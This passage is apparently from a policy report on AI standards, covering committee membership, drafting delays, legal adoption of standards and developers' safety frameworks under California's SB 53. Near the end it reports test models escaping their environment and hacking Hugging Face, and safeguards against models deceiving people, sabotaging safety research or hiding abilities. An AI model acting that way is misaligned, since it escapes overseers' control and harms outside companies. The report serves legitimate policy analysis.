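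Castleman and Ziem could find written copies of well under half of the company material, and Stokinger told them he had received some of it by telephone. Castleman (1994) reports in *ACGIH* that the next edition of the explanations dropped the citations to unpublished company material for more than 100 substances, so nobody could repeat the count from that edition.

### Two counts of the European AI committee

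Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) counted members of JTC 21, the committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act. The campaign group found most of them by searching LinkedIn for the committee's name.

| Group | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

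Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the 143 people. But the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved, so the list left out at least 57. There could easily be a bias in who advertised their membership online, since a consultant looking for clients has more to gain from mentioning the committee than a civil servant does. The group saw no reason to expect such a bias.

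The European Commission later told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group sent out in March 2025. The results are on a password-protected platform, and the Commission did not say how many people had answered. Two months before the questionnaire, it had acknowledged to the campaign group that industry had the majority.

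Much of the disagreement may be about how to classify consultants. If the 24 consultants in the LinkedIn sample were counted as independents, companies would have 38% of the members. The right category depends on who pays them, but they don't have to disclose their clients. Outsiders can't settle the matter by requesting the membership list either. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from April 2026, notes that the Court of Justice has not decided whether the public interest requires the release of such lists.

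Academic work on AI standards supports the campaign group's general picture but does not provide a better count. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the committee's members as largely from industry, and attributes the limited role of academics and civil society to a lack of resources or awareness. Researchers can do more with the World Wide Web Consortium, which standardises web technology, because it publishes the employer of everyone in its working groups. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) used these records and found that about 21% of the consortium's member organisations took part in no group. Earlier studies of the consortium counted editors, group members and mailing-list messages, and found that large companies predominated on every measure.

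Even a perfect count of seats would not measure influence. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. National delegations cast the formal votes, and a large company can join the national committee in every country where it has an office. One veteran of AI standards meetings described experts from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and all had the same line manager. Industry had more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch committees, and civil society had two of the 89 British seats.

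Other evidence suggests that large technology companies have limited influence. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, according to the European Commission. Large technology companies also pushed unsuccessfully to use ISO 42001 as the quality management standard, though the dispute delayed that work by more than a year.

Companies also have far more time to spend on standards than civil society does. For their 2025 paper *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed fifty experts on AI standards. One of them contrasted well-paid company specialists who work on standards for 80 hours a week with civil-society experts who struggle to find five. The EU pays some groups to take part, but the European trade unions' grant is €366,000 a year for standards of every kind, less than half of what Thomas estimates a single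 good AI engineer costs.

Several interviewees also said that some frontier developers, including OpenAI, are largely absent from traditional standards bodies. They prefer newer groups that work faster. A count of the European committee's members is therefore weak evidence of who would write a standard on catastrophic risk.

### Workplace limits from 1968

Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, and almost all of ACGIH's 1968 limits then became enforceable federal standards. ACGIH kept revising its list, but the legal limits did not change. In 1988 OSHA tried to update them by proposing new limits for hundreds of substances at once, mostly taken from ACGIH's newer list.

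The final rule, issued in 1989, covered 428 substances. A federal appeals court threw out the whole rule in *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992) because OSHA had not shown, for each substance, that the old limits left workers at significant risk or that employers could feasibly meet the new ones. The old limits came back into force, and most still apply, 58 years after ACGIH published the values.

About a quarter of the limits OSHA proposed to replace its outdated list may have been too lax. The government's research institute for workplace safety submitted 4,000 pages of testimony on the proposal. According to RACHEL's Environment and Health Weekly, the institute offered evidence that at least 98 of 400 proposed limits would not protect workers' health, and it had already published its own recommended limits for 50 of those substances.

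Nobody seems to have measured the age of standards across all federal regulations. Two small samples from earlier cases differ widely. ASTM had revised nine of the ten standards in the UpCodes lawsuit since the building code adopted them, while the offshore regulator updated 40 of its 125 standards in June 2026. Neither sample is random, and a newer edition doesn't prove that the old one is unsafe.

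### Drafting times and AI progress

An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, according to Roberts and Ziosi, and ISO then reviews it at least every five years. European harmonised standards take longer. In March 2026, members of the European Parliament complained that these took an average of eight years. The standards bodies replied in CEN-CENELEC's *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026) that the average was 6.1 years from the Commission's request to citation.

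Drafting alone took 3.1 years for standards that the Europeans wrote themselves and 4.4 years for those based on ISO and IEC work. Starting from an international text evidently doesn't save time on average, perhaps because more organisations have to agree on the changes. The last stage, from publication to citation, took 1.2 years, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Updated CEN CENELEC follow up to IMCO Structured Dialogue with EVP Séjourné*. The Commission was responsible for 0.9 years of that and had cut its part to 0.7 by 2026. The first AI standard reached citation in about three and a half years, which was late but still much faster than usual.

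In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new standardisation law, which it expects to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the law would set clearer deadlines and let companies rely on interim documents while a committee finished the full standard. The Parliament and the member states still have to approve it.

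AI agents can improve a lot in much less than four years. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. About thirteen months later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

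The table shows how far a standard would have got in those thirteen months if work on it had begun in October 2025.

| Type of standard | Typical time | Time used up by November 2026 | Finished in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO, shortest schedule | 18 months | 72% | April 2027 |
| ISO, longest schedule | 36 months | 36% | October 2028 |
| European, under the Commission's proposal | 4 years | 27% | October 2029 |
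| European, current average | 6.1 years | 18% | November 2031 |

Even the quickest committee would have had five months to go when Anthropic published its result. If the score kept rising by three points a month, an agent would complete every project by mid-2028, before an ISO committee on a 36-month schedule had finished. Progress may well slow before then, but a committee that picked its test questions in October 2025 could hardly have known which would still be difficult when the standard came out.

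The index measures paid work, and a model's ability to help someone build a weapon may have grown faster or more slowly. Two other leading models scored about 21% in Anthropic's table, so roughly half the gain came with a single release. If an annual review took place a month before such a release, the next review would come eleven months after it.

### Why test methods go out of date sooner

A standard can outlast such changes if it specifies who has to do what and leaves out the details of measurement. For example, a process standard that requires someone outside the development team to approve every release works the same way for a model that can do 2.5% of the projects and one that can do 41.3%. A test with fixed questions may stop being useful between those two levels because every new model passes it.

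A chemical exposure limit becomes outdated only as scientists learn more about the chemical. Benzene, for example, is the same substance it was in 1968. An AI test becomes outdated for that reason and because the models change.

This has already happened to some AI standards. Roberts and Ziosi explain that many were written for systems that sort things into categories, such as one that selects job applicants. An evaluator can check whether such a system picks men and women at similar rates. But a language model writes text for thousands of purposes, so there may be no single set of decisions to compare. ISO and the IEC published a specification on unwanted bias in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT became popular, but it doesn't deal specifically with language models.

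Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that detailed specifications give developers clearer guidance but become obsolete sooner. Process standards last longer partly because they require less. A rule that developers must "use a suitable test" will never go out of date, but a company could follow it with a bad test. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the European AI committee, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the usual focus on process tends to make it harder to enforce an outcome.

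### Getting a new edition into law

After a committee revises a standard, federal agencies normally need a new rulemaking to adopt the new edition. Van Arsdale and Frazier put the Transportation Department's average time for a rule at 1.5 years, less than half the FDA's. A dynamic reference takes no time because it adopts each new edition automatically.

Congress chose a middle way for toys in the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which requires them to meet a safety standard from ASTM. When ASTM revises the standard, it notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The new edition becomes binding 180 days later unless the Commission decides within the first 90 days that the revision does not improve safety, in which case the old edition stays in force.

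Suppose a committee takes two years to revise a standard:

| How the law adopts the new edition | Delay after the revision | Total time | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking at the FDA's average speed | 3.5 years | 5.5 years | The old edition stays |
| Rulemaking at the Transportation Department's average speed | 1.5 years | 3.5 years | The old edition stays |
| Toy-safety procedure | 180 days | 2.5 years | The new edition binds |
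| Dynamic reference | None | 2 years | The new edition binds |

The averages cover rules of all kinds, so a rule that only changes the edition of a standard may go faster. The toy-safety procedure is nearly as quick as a dynamic reference, and it lets a public official stop a bad revision. A dynamic reference carries the greatest constitutional risk because no official can do that. The FRONTIER Act's yearly reviews would still rely on rulemaking, the slowest of these routes.

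The toy-safety procedure works only if the agency can judge a revision in 90 days. That is probably manageable for toys, which the Commission's staff know well, but it would be much harder for a new method of testing whether a model can deceive its developers. If the staff couldn't tell whether the method was an improvement, it would still become law.

The agency also has to compare the new edition with the old one, so a poor standard can pass if it is slightly better than its predecessor. If the procedure had applied to workplace chemicals since 1971, ACGIH's revisions would have become law within months, and many workers would probably have had better protection than the 1968 limits gave them. But faster adoption would also have required employers to follow limits for Dow's and DuPont's products that the two companies' employees had helped to set. OSHA could have rejected those limits only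 if they were no safer than the old ones, and many of the 98 that the government's researchers criticised might have passed that test.

### Leaving the leading edge to other bodies

None of these procedures shortens the two years of drafting. Roberts and Ziosi considered three ways around this, including letting new organisations replace ISO and its counterparts, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did for internet protocols. But internet companies needed common protocols for their products to work together, whereas an AI model works without a shared safety standard, so developers have less reason to write a good one unless somebody pressures them.

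Another option was to speed up the traditional standards bodies. ISO and the IEC already have a procedure for approving texts written by outside organisations. Roberts and Ziosi think this procedure would still be slow compared with AI development, and that its lighter scrutiny would make capture more likely.

They prefer to divide the work. Traditional standards bodies would write general standards, mostly on processes and management, for well-established or "trailing-edge" problems. Industry consortia and government AI institutes would write detailed technical specifications for "leading-edge" matters and revise them as models change. For example, a standard might require developers to evaluate their models for safety, and a benchmark from the consortium MLCommons could supply the test.

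Their evidence comes from a case study of fairness in language models, which they don't claim is representative. Fairness is unusually difficult for an international committee because countries disagree about what it means. One interviewee said that a standard based on an American rule of thumb for detecting hiring discrimination would be illegal to use in Britain. A committee would agree more easily that a model shouldn't help anyone build a biological weapon, but it would have much less experience to draw on when deciding how to test for that. Very little about catastrophic risk would therefore count as trailing-edge.

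Some of the experts interviewed also said that efforts to include more people had slowed the work, because newcomers reopened questions that the committee had almost settled. One estimated that a new participant needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. By that estimate, someone who joined the shortest ISO project at its start would be only just comfortable with the process when the project ended.

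Dividing the work is a sensible way to keep tests up to date, but it could let the least balanced bodies, such as the Frontier Model Forum, set the questions and pass marks. A government institute would be more independent, though Roberts and Ziosi found that the traditional bodies had weak links with such institutes.

A legislature could use the same division without letting the industry choose the tests. It could put the lasting process requirements into the law and have a public agency keep a list of accepted tests that it could change without waiting for a committee. Developers could propose tests for the list. The agency would need the authority to remove a test as soon as newer models made it obsolete.

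## What developers' safety frameworks show about the laws in operation

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so outsiders can now see what companies promise when they write their own rules. In response, Anthropic and OpenAI each keep two documents, one to comply with the law and another to set out their own views.

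Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework just before California's SB 53 took effect. It uses that document to meet its duties under the law, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. OpenAI did much the same in May. OpenAI (2026) still calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its compliance document under SB 53 and as a public summary under the European code of practice.

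The companies have a reasonable explanation for keeping their own policies separate from the documents the law requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers such as existential threats, whereas SB 53's definition starts at about fifty deaths. OpenAI wants room to go further than the law in its own policy. But California's legislature had cited the voluntary frameworks as the practice it was making mandatory. A company with two documents can keep its more ambitious promises in the one that the Attorney General can't enforce.

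### Which standards the frameworks name

xAI (2025), the company's first framework under the law, deals with SB 53's clause on standards in two sentences. It "references" NIST's risk framework, ISO 42001 and practices from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, and promises to evaluate them every year and build them into tests and safeguards. xAI (2026), the version in force since 30 June, keeps the promise but leaves out the Forum. OpenAI's approach is "informed by" NIST's framework and ISO 42001, and draws on the evaluation group METR's original proposal for policies of this kind.

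| Document | AI standards named | Security standards named | Frontier Model Forum | Effect on the company's stated duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, December 2025 | NIST's risk framework, ISO 42001 | None | A source of best practices | A yearly review of the standards |
| Anthropic's voluntary policy, February 2026 | None | RAND Security Level 4, as advice to the whole industry | Not named | None |
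| OpenAI, May 2026 | NIST's risk framework, ISO 42001 | ISO 27001 and three related standards | One of several sources of feedback | Some, for security |
| xAI, June 2026 | NIST's risk framework, ISO 42001 | NIST 800-171, revision 3 | Not named | A yearly review, and some for security |

None of the four frameworks cites a particular Forum paper or another developer's framework, though xAI's first version used a test for flattery that Anthropic had introduced. The references to AI standards have very little effect on what the frameworks contain. OpenAI could delete the sentence that names ISO 42001 without changing any test, risk tier or approval step in its framework.

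The references to security standards are firmer. OpenAI reports that it holds ISO 27001 certification. An outside auditor can withdraw that certification, and the company would then no longer meet its own framework. xAI names a specific revision of a NIST standard, so its reference is static. Information security has had detailed standards and experienced auditors for years, so a company can name a standard and know what it is promising.

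OpenAI also commits to keeping its framework "state-of-the-art", a phrase from the European code. Because OpenAI makes this promise in its Californian document, the state could arguably enforce it. That would bring a European test into California's law without any legislator having voted for it.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, and other developers modelled theirs on it. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would need, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. It also moved RAND Security Level 4, which is meant to stop even governments from stealing a model, from the company's commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

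Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It added a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally.

Anthropic's main reason was that risk depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, gives a second reason. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit it.

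Some of the new promises depend explicitly on competitors. If all the developers with highly capable models can argue strongly that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match them, and will delay its own models if necessary. This promise lapses if even one of those developers can't make that argument. Anthropic also promises to make "a significant effort" to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a release to do so.

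Williams and Freund objected that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also feared that other companies would use it as an excuse, and noted that Anthropic would mostly be assessing itself. After a closer look they became more favourable, because they preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. A footnote in the old policy had also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

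The footnote makes the change smaller than it first appears, but Anthropic now starts from a weaker rule and tightens it only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Under the old policy, it would have had to justify relaxing a strict rule.

SB 53 did not limit any of this. The policy is voluntary, and a footnote in the new version says that separate documents cover the company's duties under SB 53. Even if the pledge had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have withdrawn it by publishing the new text with a justification within thirty days, which is close to what it did anyway. When Anthropic published that framework, it wrote that the law ensures such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". That is accurate, but the law still lets a company abandon them if it publishes the change and its reasons.

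Anthropic (2026) lists three more versions by the end of May. One clarified that the company remains free to pause, and another let the trust that helps choose its directors approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. Anthropic issued version 3.4 on 8 July, the fifth version in under five months. Companies can revise their frameworks quickly enough that they are unlikely to go out of date, but they can also weaken them just as quickly.

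### xAI removes its numerical limits

The xAI framework is the company's document under SB 53, so its June revision is a more direct test of the statute. The December version set two numerical limits. xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to lie. The MASK limit was lenient, but the limit on restricted questions was somewhat demanding, since a model that answered ten out of 200 would fail.

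The June version contains neither limit. xAI now promises to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The state could have checked test results against the old limits, but to prove a breach of the new promise it would have to dispute xAI's judgement. The June version does not explain the change, though xAI may have published the required justification elsewhere.

The new version is better in other ways. xAI added harmful manipulation to the risks covered and now plans for attackers backed by governments, whereas before it claimed only to stop thieves without state support. Developers can also have good reasons to avoid fixed numbers, since tests become obsolete. But vague promises are safer for a company under SB 53, so every developer has a reason to write the way xAI now does, although one revision isn't enough to establish that this was xAI's motive.

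In the June text, xAI also says that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but the text sets out no tiers. That sentence and several near it match, almost word for word, OpenAI's framework, which was published a month earlier and does have tiers. xAI may have adapted OpenAI's text, or both companies may have worked from a common source. METR (2025) had already released a template with sample language into the public domain.

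### A ratchet, a floor or common drafting

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) recorded which of nine elements appeared in each of the twelve company policies that existed in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. All twelve described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven said they would try to bring out a model's full abilities when testing it.

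These counts show which subjects the companies cover, but a weak condition for halting a release counts as much as a strict one. METR originally proposed such policies, so it was partly measuring the spread of its own idea.

The thresholds for biological weapons are especially alike. Most concern a model that helps someone with modest training make a known weapon, but they differ in what they compare the model with. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that stays fixed as AI improves. Meta, in the version of its framework that METR quotes, considered how far AI would "uniquely enable" an attack. If help from Meta's model no longer counts as unique once a competitor's model offers it too, Meta's threshold becomes harder to reach as the industry's models become more dangerous.

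Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tried to judge quality as well. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The results for the five large American developers were:

| Developer | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
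| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D | F | D |

The Institute found that all five had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. Only months earlier, METR had counted all four among the companies with conditions for halting a release.

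The grades are a rough measure. The Institute aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and one of the reviewers leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Reviewers chose their own weights, and the Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. The Institute also added indicators on military use and safety incidents, so a lower overall grade does not necessarily mean a worse framework.

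Developers' safety frameworks have become broader or more detailed. Google DeepMind added manipulation, misaligned models and internal use, and Meta described its risks in more detail. But the commitments that would be hardest to keep, on pausing and on numerical limits, have weakened. Shared legal requirements therefore explain the frameworks' similarities better than a steady rise in strictness does. SB 53 and the European code require companies to address many of the same subjects, and common drafting explains some of the wording. These requirements don't settle how strict a framework must be.

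Criteria from outside the AI industry would be more informative, because every developer could score badly on them at once. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores company frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

All this evidence comes from a handful of companies in less than a year under the law, and most of it is what they write about themselves. A company may also do more than it promises, particularly when the law penalizes overpromising.

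### Enforcement in the first year

The first public accusation came within six weeks. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of skipping safeguards the framework required at that level. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

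OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. It also conceded that it had no definitive test of such independence and relied on substitute measures. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

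Outsiders could make this accusation only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its safety report, which is a benefit of disclosure. But OpenAI was interpreting a rule it had written, after building the model the rule was supposed to constrain. It isn't clear who would win in court. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but they are wary of imposing penalties under an unclear rule.

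The law did not cover a much more serious event. In July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. The state did not consider the OpenAI incident serious enough for SB 53's reporting duty, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The incident would probably count as a control incident under the federal guidance.

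Officials elsewhere turned to older laws. In a letter of 4 August on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* cites possible violations of consumer protection and data privacy statutes, which don't depend on what the company wrote in its framework.

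OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. These changes would cover the Hugging Face attack, but they might not cover a near miss in which a model broke out of its developer's own controls and went no further.

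By early December California's Attorney General had apparently announced no action under SB 53, and no state's audit duty had begun.

### The case for disclosure first

California chose this approach deliberately. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then asked a group of experts for advice. They published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. The California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" meant to carry out the report's recommendations.

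*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the fullest case for this approach. Lawmakers who act before they have enough evidence may entrench a bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. It leaves companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose them, while public bodies check the claims. Lawmakers can then use what they learn to write firmer rules.

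Anyone can compare xAI's two frameworks and see what the second leaves out. Illinois copied California's law and added audits. Anthropic has proposed a federal regime that would include catastrophic-risk testing and the licensing of evaluators. It wants Congress to leave state laws in place unless Congress enacts something at least as strong. Companies may have several motives for making such proposals, but a legislature can use the proposals regardless.

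The laws rely on developers' safety frameworks more than anyone has been able to check them. The public learned of the year's most informative event because OpenAI chose to disclose it, and a law designed to gather evidence did not require a report. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In November they still listed how detailed a framework should be among the choices the state had to make. Several contributors to their report have since taken jobs with the organisations involved, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's emergency services office, though they finished their work on it first.

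Waiting for evidence is a sound policy only if companies have to disclose evidence that could count against them. Rules could require developers to state their release limits in a form that outsiders can check, and to explain publicly why they remove any limit. SB 53 gives no California agency clear authority to require checkable limits, so the legislature would probably have to act. New York's Department of Financial Services could try to require them as early as January, using its power to add publication requirements.
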